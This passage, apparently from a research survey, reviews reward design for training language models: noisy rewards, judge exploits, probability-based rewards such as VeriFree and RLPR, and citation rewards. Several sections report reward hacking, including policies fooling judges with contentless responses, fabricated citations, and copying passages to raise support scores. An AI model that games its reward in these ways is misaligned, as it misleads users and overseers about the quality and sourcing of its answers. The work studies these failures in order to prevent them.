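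Policies can tolerate a lot of random noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, so that correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. In another study, on programming problems, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of the clean run when researchers reversed the rewards for up to 15 percent of groups.

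Some of this apparent tolerance may come from what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Its earlier training data probably included many of the test problems. But in the reversed-reward experiment, Qwen2.5-7B stopped learning when the rewards for half the questions were reversed, as the error-rate formula predicts. Its improvement with 40 percent reversed therefore probably came from the rewards that were still correct.

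Tolerance also varies between models and kinds of noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of questions were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4. In the programming study, reversing the rewards of just 10 percent of individual answers, rather than whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Noise can also damage abilities unrelated to the training task. When Cai and colleagues trained a Llama model on mathematics with noisy rewards, its score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent, whereas it stayed at 73.9 percent with clean rewards.

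### Making a judge harder to exploit

One defence is to fine-tune the judge to reject known contentless responses. Gupta and Joshi report that this reduced the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it across two datasets. But a new search found other responses that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. Adding more judges may not help much, because their mistakes overlap. In one study, nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

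Appeals do not necessarily solve the problem, because contentless responses that the rule rejects can still reach the judge. Reviewing only a tenth of rejected answers limits the average reward for such responses to 0.1, even if the judge always accepts them. If the program uses the judge's verdicts only to estimate the rule's error rate, the policy can't earn a reward directly by fooling the judge. Cai and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a successful appeal also changes the reward in their corrected version.

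Occasionally using a more reliable verifier helps only partly. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect verifier at every tenth step let a stalled policy recover, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the pattern that the faulty verifier rewarded.

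## VeriFree and RLPR: rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A policy can learn to fool a judge, and running the judge takes memory and time. Some training methods avoid both problems by not checking the policy's answer. The policy reasons about the question, and the method then inserts the reference answer where the policy would have written its own. The reward for the reasoning is the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer, which takes only one pass over the text to compute.

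### Deriving the reward from exact match

In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues derived such a reward, called VeriFree, from exact match. Let *x* be the question, *z* the policy's reasoning, *y* its answer and *y*\* the reference. The average exact-match reward over all the answers the policy might write after the same reasoning is:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x,z)\,[y=y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x,z)$$

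The bracket is 1 for the reference and 0 for every other answer, so the average equals the probability of the reference. So if there is only one correct wording, VeriFree has the same expected reward as a perfect verifier.

VeriFree's reward is less noisy than exact match. When the policy assigns the reference a probability of 0.5, exact match gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on which answer the policy writes, while VeriFree always gives 0.5. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting update never has a higher variance than the exact-match update. VeriFree's reward can also distinguish attempts that would all score 0 under exact match, since the policy may assign the reference a probability of 0.05 after one line of reasoning and 0.01 after another.

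The update has two parts. The first reinforces the reasoning according to how its reward compares with the rewards of other attempts at the same question. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, in proportion to the reward. Some earlier methods gave the second part full weight regardless of the reasoning. If the reasoning concluded that seven apples were left and the reference answer was six, they still trained the policy to write "6" after it.

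Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2 percent, compared with 65.9 percent for the same model trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The two methods scored within 0.5 points of each other on the smaller models.

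### What happens to a correct paraphrase

Suppose the reference is "Paris". After some reasoning, the policy puts a probability of 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "Paris, France" and 0.1 on "London". It would answer correctly 90 percent of the time, but VeriFree gives the reasoning a reward of only 0.5. Exact match would give 0 to the 40 percent of attempts that end in "Paris, France". VeriFree replaces these false negatives with a smaller reward for every attempt.

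This can give worse reasoning a higher reward. If another line of reasoning leads to "Paris" with probability 0.6 and "London" with probability 0.4, it earns 0.6, although it produces a correct answer only 60 percent of the time. In a group with these two attempts, the update favours the less accurate one.

Training also moves probability from "Paris, France" to "Paris". The policy can therefore recover by learning the reference's wording, as it can under exact match, unless it knows a different correct answer that the references omit. Gupta and Joshi interpret VeriFree as replacing the false positives of model judges with the false negatives of exact match.

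If the program had both wordings and added their probabilities, the first line of reasoning would earn 0.9. Zhou and colleagues tested the value of equivalent answers in mathematics. They sampled answers from a trained model and added those that a rule checker accepted to the references. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved only slightly when trained on the longer lists. But the method could add only wordings that the checker accepted, and mathematical answers vary less than names and descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show that longer lists would help as little in open-domain question answering.

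### RLPR's mean probability

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unlikely token can make it tiny. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the product with the mean. If *p* with subscript *t* is the probability of the reference's token number *t*, given the reasoning and the reference's earlier tokens, the score is:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} p_t$$

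RLPR compares a reference answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one whose first token has probability 0.05 instead. The product of the probabilities rises fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.032, while the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. A low probability on the first token may just mean that the policy would have used a synonym.

The difference between the product and the mean of the token probabilities grows with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the mean is 0.9 at any length, but the product is 0.59 for five tokens, 0.005 for 50 and less than one in a billion for 200.

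However, the mean gives partial credit to wrong answers, as word-overlap F1 does. Suppose the reference is "June 16, 1911" and the policy is nearly certain to give the year as 1909. If each of the three parts is one token, their probabilities might be close to 1, 1 and 0. The product is then about 0, but the mean is about 0.67.

The formula also leaves out the marker that closes the answer, so the probability of any answer that begins with the reference counts toward the reward. If "Paris" is one token, "Paris, France" would count, and the reasoning in the earlier example would earn 0.9 instead of 0.5. "Paris, Texas" would count too. "The city of Paris" would still lower the reward because it begins with a different token.

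Yu and colleagues then adjust the score for how easy the reference is to guess. They compute *r*′, the score when the policy gets no reasoning at all, and use the improvement as the reward:

$$\hat r = \min(\max(r - r', 0), 1)$$

If the reference is "No" and the policy gives it a probability of 0.5 without reasoning and 0.8 with reasoning, the reward is 0.3. Under GRPO, the subtraction alone has no effect, because *r*′ is the same for every attempt at a question and cancels out. The benefit must therefore come from setting negative rewards to zero, which gives the same reward to all reasoning that lowers the reference's probability.

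The last step drops questions on which the rewards barely vary, since GRPO would otherwise magnify trivial differences. A graded reward has no clear boundary between right and wrong, so Yu and colleagues compare the standard deviation of each question's rewards with a threshold based on the recent average of these standard deviations.

They tested each part by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without it. TheoremQA and Minerva are benchmarks of mathematical and scientific problems, and scores are percentages.

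| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without the correction for guessing | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without filtering | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Product instead of mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |

The version with the product scored below the untrained model. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Yu and colleagues had not restricted their training data to short reference answers. Across seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6 percent, compared with 52.6 for a rule checker, 52.0 for a trained verifier and 49.4 for their reproduction of VeriFree.

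These results may not carry over to factual questions. Yu and colleagues removed questions that need only recall, and their examples include the capital of China and the year of Mark Twain's birth. Neither they nor Zhou and colleagues trained a search agent.

### How well the score separates right from wrong

Yu and colleagues also tested the reward without training on it. They used general questions from WebInstruct and mathematics questions from DeepScaleR. A publicly available model wrote eight responses to each question, and human annotators marked each response correct or incorrect. From each set, Yu and colleagues kept 50 questions that had both correct and incorrect responses.

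They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the general questions, the rule checker reached 0.61 and the trained verifier 0.69, while Gupta and Joshi put RLPR at about 0.90. On mathematics, the rule checker reached 0.95 and the trained verifier 0.92, so RLPR had much less room to improve on them.

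For a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, the AUC equals (1 + *J*)/2, so the two figures for general questions correspond to a *J* of 0.22 for the rule and 0.38 for the trained verifier. Both are weak signals, although 50 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

A reward can have a high AUC and still give correct paraphrases too little credit. Suppose that, among three attempts, the reference wording gets a reward of 0.9, a correct paraphrase gets 0.3 and a wrong answer gets 0.1. The AUC is 1 because both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, but the paraphrase is below the mean reward of 0.43, so GRPO discourages it.

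### Later attempts to credit other wordings

VeriFree and RLPR ignore the answer that the policy actually writes. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score that answer by checking whether the reasoning that tends to produce it also tends to produce the reference. For a written answer *a* and a group of *M* lines of reasoning, the reward is:

$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi(a \mid x,z_j)\,\pi(y^* \mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi(a \mid x,z_j)}$$

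The earlier line of reasoning put 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "Paris, France" and 0.1 on "London". If the policy is equally likely to produce a second one that puts 0.1 on "Paris" and 0.9 on "London", the average rewards are 0.43 for "Paris", 0.50 for "Paris, France" and 0.14 for "London". The paraphrase gets the highest average reward because the policy writes it only after the better reasoning.

The average of this reward over all the policy's answers still equals its exact-match rate. A policy that always wrote "Paris, France" and gave "Paris" no probability would therefore receive 0. The reward also reflects which answers the policy tends to confuse, rather than which answers mean the same thing. In one training example, the wrong answer 13 received 0.313 when the reference was 14.

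Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 general questions. The four-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7 percent on six benchmarks when trained with their reward, compared with 47.7 with a trained verifier, 46.5 with exact match and 44.9 with VeriFree. Training with their reward took 67.4 hours, compared with 45.2 with exact match. VeriFree has the same expected reward as exact match but lower variance. The lower variance helped with mathematical training data, where VeriFree scored five points above exact match, but not with the general questions.

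Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that RLPR trains the policy to fit the reference's wording too closely. They had a language model reword the reference answers, checked 2,000 of them by hand and found them all valid. During training, a policy trained with their own reward, DARL, gave the reworded answers more probability than an RLPR policy did. Gupta and Joshi cite this as evidence that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit. But the DARL policy also gave more probability to the original answers, so its advantage was not limited to paraphrases.

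DARL adds a small bonus to RLPR's score when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference. It assumes that two answers with similar probabilities after the same reasoning probably agree. A wrong answer can also receive the bonus, because DARL does not compare the answers' meanings.

DARL averaged 46.5 percent on seven benchmarks of logic, programming and writing, while RLPR averaged 37.0 percent. The bonus probably explains only part of this difference. When Huang, Lin and colleagues removed the bonus from DARL and tested it on three benchmarks, its average fell by only 3.5 points. In the main results, DARL led RLPR by about 10 points on those same three benchmarks.

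### When the reference is a paragraph

A paragraph can be worded well in many ways, and the probability of reproducing any one wording exactly is close to zero. One solution is to reward the logarithm of the probability. If 200 tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the product is almost zero but its logarithm is about −21, and raising any token's probability still changes the logarithm noticeably. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes log-probabilities as generally more practical for long references, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses them as a reward.

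In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on long answers. They trained two models with three billion parameters each on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and, separately, on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long responses. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the models directly on the reference answers without any reasoning. The table shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the reference text. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect.

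| Model and data | Untrained | Probability (VeriFree) | Mean probability | Log-probability | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The models learned nothing on proofs from VeriFree's reward, as expected from the vanishing probabilities. The mean and log-probability rewards both worked, but neither did better than fine-tuning, and the models almost stopped reasoning. With the log-probability reward, the Llama model's reasoning on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, and it shrank just as much with the mean reward.

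Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning, which would push the policy toward shorter reasoning. Penalties for short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but worsened the results. On math problems with short answers, reasoning length also fell at first under log-probability rewards but then recovered. They also mention an earlier study in which a related reward beat fine-tuning on long answers after roughly ten times as much training.

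Perplexity measures how well a model predicts one particular text, so even a clear improvement would not show that the model writes better answers. A response that gives the same facts in a different order can be just as useful and still have a very low probability. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) therefore uses rules to score the policy's own response against checkable elements of content and style, which a language model extracts from the long reference before training.

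## Rewards for citing sources and what they fail to check

A long answer has no single reference string to match, but a person or program can compare each of its statements with a source. If the policy has to cite its sources, the person or program only has to check whether the cited passage supports each statement, not whether the statement is true.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the main argument for this approach in *WebGPT*. They argued that it is easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true, because the claim may be vague or subjective, or may take expertise to assess. A clear procedure for judging support is also easier to write down, which helps raters agree.

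### Human ratings of answers with evidence

WebGPT is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that browses the web through text commands. One command saves an extract from the current page as a reference, and the model later writes its answer from these extracts. Nakano and colleagues showed people pairs of answers with their references and asked which they preferred. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons to predict people's preferences. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. In 56 percent of comparisons, raters preferred its answer to one written by a person using the same browser.

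Nakano and colleagues also warned that this training encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, had to back each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. They trained a reward model on these judgments and on the raters' preferences between answers. On a subset of questions people had typed into Google, raters found 80 percent of the best system's answers both plausible and supported.

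Support was a poor guide to truth on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 percent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation encourages this error. The model can't support the true answer with a quotation if no page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

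### Citation recall and citation precision

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to score every rollout. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that checks citations automatically. Its support checker, a model with 11 billion parameters, takes a passage and a sentence and returns 1 if the passage supports the whole sentence and 0 otherwise.

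One of ALCE's two citation measures is citation recall, the share of sentences supported by the passages they cite. If a sentence cites several passages, the checker evaluates them together. A sentence without a citation scores 0.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to a supported sentence. Let *s* be a sentence, *C* the set of passages it cites, and φ the checker's verdict. A cited passage *c* counts as irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the other passages support it without *c*:

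$$\varphi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if the cited passages together support its sentence and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

The table applies both measures to a three-sentence answer about the 1900 Olympics with four citations.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Sentence score | Citation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
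| Paris hosted the 1900 Olympics. | A names the host city; B describes the city's museums | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| The Games were part of a world's fair and were the first to include women. | C covers the fair; D covers the women | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
| Charlotte Cooper won the women's singles in tennis. | None | 0 | None |

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites passages A and B, the second cites C and D, and the third cites nothing. Citation recall is 2/3 because the third sentence scores 0, even though it is true. Citation precision is 3/4 because B is irrelevant, as A supports the first sentence without it. C and D both count because the second sentence loses its support if either one is removed.

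Gao and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts agreed with human ones on 85.1 percent of sentences and 77.6 percent of citations. The average scores were also close, so the checker's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections must have roughly cancelled out. If each tested system contributed the same number of sentences, the checker rejected about 12 percent of the supported sentences and accepted about 18 percent of the unsupported ones. That gives a *J* of about 0.7, which would be enough to train on if the errors were random.

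But selecting answers by their automatic citation score inflates that score. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several short answers, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points and the human score by only 4.6. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9. Reinforcement learning optimizes the score much more strongly than choosing among four answers does.

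The citation measures also need a separate check on content. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by returning the top search result, or just its first two sentences, and citing it. Models trained with rewards for the share of supported sentences have learned similar copying.

### Three rewards for one response

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's measures into rewards for training Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They first trained it on cited answers written by ChatGPT, because the original model rarely cited anything. They then trained it with three rewards, each attached to a different part of the response.

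| Reward | What earns +0.2 | What earns −0.2 | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Each listed answer in the response | Each missing answer | End of the response |
| Citation recall | Each supported sentence | Each unsupported sentence | End of the sentence |
| Citation precision | Each useful citation | Each other citation | Closing bracket of the citation |

In the Olympics example, the sentences earn 0.2 in total and the citations earn 0.4, for a total citation reward of 0.6. If the checker fails to combine passages C and D, the second sentence and both its citations lose their credit, and this single error lowers the total to −0.6.

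Deleting the true but uncited sentence about Charlotte Cooper would raise the citation rewards from 0.6 to 0.8. The correctness reward discourages this only if Cooper is on the list of expected answers, in which case the deletion lowers the correctness reward by 0.4 and raises the citation rewards by 0.2. If she isn't on the list, the policy gets a higher reward by leaving her out.

Huang, Hu and colleagues used the rewards in two stages. In the first, they had the model write answers one sentence at a time, kept the eight best partial answers at each step, and trained the model on the best complete answers. In the second, they trained the model with PPO.

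After both stages, citation recall on ELI5 had risen from 49.7 to 60.9 percent and citation precision from 45.7 to 60.2 percent. The share of expected claims that appeared in the answers fell slightly, from 12.0 to 11.5 percent. On ASQA, citation recall rose from 74.8 to 77.8 percent, and the share of listed answers found rose from 35.6 to 40.1 percent. Combining the three rewards into one score for the whole response worked less well, with citation precision of 50.6 percent on ELI5 and 69.4 percent on ASQA, compared with 60.2 and 76.3 percent for the separate rewards.

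The checker that supplied the citation rewards in the first stage also scored the final answers, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to write sentences that this checker scores highly. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model had not trained on, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3 to 66.1 percent, but the share of claims that were factual barely changed, from 83.5 to 83.8 percent.

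Huang, Hu and colleagues also tried removing some of the rewards, using only the first stage and training a separate model for each dataset. Answers in the third dataset, QAMPARI, are lists, such as the films in which a given actor appears. The table gives the share of expected answers or claims found and the citation recall, both in percent.

| Rewards | ASQA found | ASQA citation recall | QAMPARI found | QAMPARI citation recall | ELI5 found | ELI5 citation recall |
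|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 41.1 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 11.2 | 62.9 |

Training on citation rewards alone produced well-supported answers that left out more of what the question asked for. The effect was largest on QAMPARI, where the model found 12.6 percent of the expected answers, compared with 23.1 percent when trained on correctness alone.

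### Substring match inside the correctness reward

The correctness reward still depends on string matching for two of the three datasets, ASQA and QAMPARI. A listed answer counts only if it appears word for word in the response, so a correct date in another format gets −0.2 even if its citation is perfect. For ELI5, the support checker instead tests whether the response contains each of three claims that a language model extracted from a human-written answer.

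The correctness reward has no penalty for wrong items, so the familiar weakness of substring match also appeared on QAMPARI. The model trained on correctness alone wrote longer lists, averaging 15.3 tokens instead of 11.2. It found more of the expected answers, but the share of its listed items that were correct fell from 20.7 to 18.1 percent. The citation rewards partly make up for the missing penalty, because each listed item counts as a sentence and an unsupported item loses 0.2, plus another 0.2 if it has a citation.

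### Bad answers that pass the check

A support checker doesn't test whether the source is reliable. When asked whether a wish will come true if you dream about it, WebGPT relied on an unreliable page and answered that the power of thought can make it come true. Menick and colleagues rejected a fixed list of trusted sources as a solution because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest. A reliable source can also mislead, since one study may look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

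A supported statement can also fail to answer the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing the same claim. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible. Citation recall would give it full credit because the checker's input doesn't include the question.

A citation can also earn the full reward when the source played no part in producing the answer, because a model can answer from memory and then look for a passage that supports what it wrote. This can mislead readers who take citations as a record of where the answer came from. Rewards that require citations for intermediate steps check more of the reasoning, but they still can't show what caused the model to give its answer.

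Finding a source after writing an answer often fails. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ELI5 questions from memory, then used a search program to attach the closest passage to each sentence. These answers contained 18.6 percent of the expected claims, but their citation recall was only 15.5 percent. When ChatGPT read the passages first, its answers contained 12.0 percent of the expected claims and had a citation recall of 51.1 percent. A citation reward would therefore give higher scores to the answers with fewer of the expected claims.

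The model that Huang, Hu and colleagues trained still made a similar mistake. They read its responses to 30 questions and found that almost a third of the citation errors were citations of irrelevant passages. Once, the model explained the spin states of electrons from memory and cited two passages that did not mention them. Most of the other errors came from misreading a passage, as when the model mistook the title of a singer's solo album for the name of a band.

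### Good answers that fail the check

GopherCite could give only one quote per answer, so it could not properly support claims that need several sources. ALCE lets the checker read several passages together, but its precision rule can still count useful citations as irrelevant. Suppose a sentence states two facts, and passage A supports only the first, while passages B and C each support only the second. B does not support the whole sentence alone, and A and C support it without B, so ALCE counts B as irrelevant. It counts C as irrelevant for the same reason, although the sentence needs one of the two. Citation precision is therefore 1/3, and a policy can raise it to 1 by deleting either B or C, even if readers would welcome a second source.

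Gao and colleagues also note that their checker has no category for partial support. It may mark a citation as irrelevant when human raters could credit it for supporting part of a supported sentence.

The checker can also miss support when a sentence words the evidence differently from the passage. Unlike string matching, it is meant to recognise paraphrases, but by a rough estimate from the human comparison, it rejects one supported sentence in eight. If sentences close to the source's wording pass more reliably, the reward encourages the policy to stay close to that wording. Huang, Hu and colleagues noticed that their model's responses became more extractive after training, taking more of their text directly from the passages.

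Other true claims have no passage to cite. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. There may be no source that states this, and proving it from sources would mean listing the occupations of every president. Ordinary facts can also lack a passage to cite when the search is limited. Huang, Hu and colleagues gave their model five passages per question, which contained 57.7 percent of the expected answers on ASQA and 20.5 percent on QAMPARI. A policy that includes one of the remaining answers can earn the correctness reward but will usually lose citation reward.

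### ATTRICITE: exact match on the cited paper

Rewarding support allows any suitable source to earn credit. A simpler rule fixes the correct source in advance, applying exact match to a document instead of an answer string. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule to train an agent to find a citation hidden from a scientific passage. The agent could search Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for up to five actions. It earned 1 if it selected the paper that the original author had cited and 0 for any other paper.

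They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, with GRPO on only 350 passages, using groups of eight rollouts. Accuracy on 299 test passages rose from 49.4 to 59.8 percent. Most of the gain came from better searching. The cited paper appeared in the agent's search results for 68.1 percent of the passages, up from 58.6 percent. When it appeared, the agent selected it 87.7 percent of the time, up from 84.2 percent.

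The reward can reject an equally good source. A reviewer examined 100 of the passages and found that 15 had a plausible alternative to the recorded citation. In one test passage, the author credited FlashAttention with using GPU memory more efficiently and cited the second FlashAttention paper. The agent chose the first, whose title describes the method as memory-efficient, and scored 0 in all three test runs. Choi and colleagues count this as a real error because the author cited a specific version, though a reader who wants evidence for the claim might find the first paper just as useful.

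Matching the author's choice does not guarantee that the citation supports the claim either. Of the 100 recorded citations, 68 directly supported their passages, five partly supported them, 20 gave background, six were merely related, and one was unclear. Selecting any of these papers earns the full reward. Choi and colleagues present the rule as a measure of finding the intended source and leave support for the claim to a separate check.

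They also tried a softer reward, which added 0.1 whenever the cited paper appeared in the search results. With 350 training passages, accuracy was 52.0 percent with this reward and 59.8 percent with exact match. With 1,000 passages, it was 58.3 and 59.0 percent, respectively. They report one training run for each combination, so the first gap may partly reflect chance, but neither comparison suggests that the bonus helped.

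### Fake citations and the reward explanation

ATTRICITE's agent can select only papers that its search has returned, but a language model answering from memory can invent them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked whether training rewards teach models to do this. The suspected mechanism is that evaluators who don't check the references prefer answers that look well sourced.

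Naboulsi registered the predictions and statistical tests before collecting answers. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known sources, 100 concerned real but rarely cited ones, and 100 had no correct source. The main study used 12 openly available models from three families. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive stages of further training. Every model answered each question under four prompts: the question alone, the question with a request for at least two citations, the question with permission to express uncertainty, and the question with a request for a long answer but no mention of citations.

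The models produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in research and legal databases, and a language model with web search reviewed the ones the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation.

Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate of the further-trained models from 34.2 to 73.7 percent. The rate for base models fell from 9.0 to 0.8 percent, mostly because they often gave no citations. Asking for citations led to 28.4 points more fabrication than asking for a long answer, so longer answers don't explain the increase. After Naboulsi added three more models, the increase among further-trained models was almost the same. But one of the added models was a base model whose fabrication rate rose, so the drop does not hold for all base models.

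Naboulsi registered the prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply across training stages for real but rarely cited sources, where a model is unlikely to have memorized the reference and would benefit most from inventing one. The prediction failed, because fabrication rose sharply with further training for all three kinds of question but no more steeply for those about rarely cited sources. The study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with 12 models and an 83 percent chance with 15, and the estimate with 15 was slightly in the opposite direction.

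Naboulsi also tested what a careless evaluator would reward by training a simple classifier on visible features of the citations, such as their number and format, with no information about whether they were real. The classifier ranked the further-trained model's answer above the base model's in 85.8 percent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6 percent, close to chance. A reward based on these features would therefore mostly favor answers with more citations. ALCE's measures would not credit a fake reference, because the checker would have no passage to read.

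The study does not show that rewards caused the fabrication, because Naboulsi compared finished models and never changed a reward during training. Models with further training are also better at following instructions, so they may supply citations when asked, whether or not they know any. Most of the increase in fabrication had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, which fits instruction-following at least as well as reward hacking.

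The fabrication rates are also uncertain. In a hand-checked sample, the checking procedure caught 78 percent of the fake citations, and about a fifth of the citations it flagged as fake were real. Only Naboulsi labelled the sample.

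## Rewarding the share of supported sentences, and the copying it produced

Citation recall checks each sentence against the passages it cites. A simpler reward ignores citations and checks each sentence against all the passages in the model's prompt. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models with this reward, and some of the models learned to copy most of their answers from the passages.

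Let an answer *y* have *n* sentences, and let *g* be the support checker's estimate of the probability that the passages *P* support a sentence. The reward is the share of sentences for which this probability is at least 0.5:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\,[\,g(y_s, P) \ge 0.5\,]$$

Because the reward is an average, an answer with one supported sentence earns as much as an answer with ten.

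### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. They call any other sentence authored. Suppose a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied, and the checker accepts a share *s* with subscript *c* of the copied sentences and a share *s* with subscript *a* of the authored ones. Then:

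$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model writes itself, the reward rises as the share of copied sentences grows, even if the model's own sentences get no better.

Before training, the checker rejected 15.3 percent of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself on ASQA, but only 4.2 percent of those it copied. The expected reward is therefore 0.847 + 0.111ρ, where ρ is the share of sentences that are copied. Replacing one of four self-written sentences with a copied one raises the expected reward by about 0.028. This gain is small, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so it can still produce a large advantage. The checker accepted copied sentences more often for all four models and all four question sets that Pham and colleagues sampled.

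The checker prefers copied sentences at least partly because they contain fewer errors. In RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses written from given passages, human annotators marked unsupported content in 12.2 percent of authored sentences and 1.9 percent of copied ones.

Copying therefore reduces unsupported statements, and some researchers encourage it. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, also found on RAGTruth that responses with more copying contained fewer statements unfaithful to the passages, and they trained a model to prefer such responses. Pham and colleagues accept that the plain reward suits applications meant to quote verbatim. They object that a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source, so a high score is weak evidence that the model can summarise or combine passages correctly. That ability matters most for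 questions like those in ELI5 and ExpertQA, where a good answer usually can't be assembled from existing sentences.

### What the models learned

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, with eight answers per question. They prompted the model to answer in its own words and to say when the passages did not contain the answer.

The table shows results on ASQA, in percent except for length. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous when the question is about a song. The last column gives the share of ASQA's listed answers that appear in the response. ASQA's name for this metric is exact match, although it works like substring matching.

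| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Vacuous sentences | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 41.8 |

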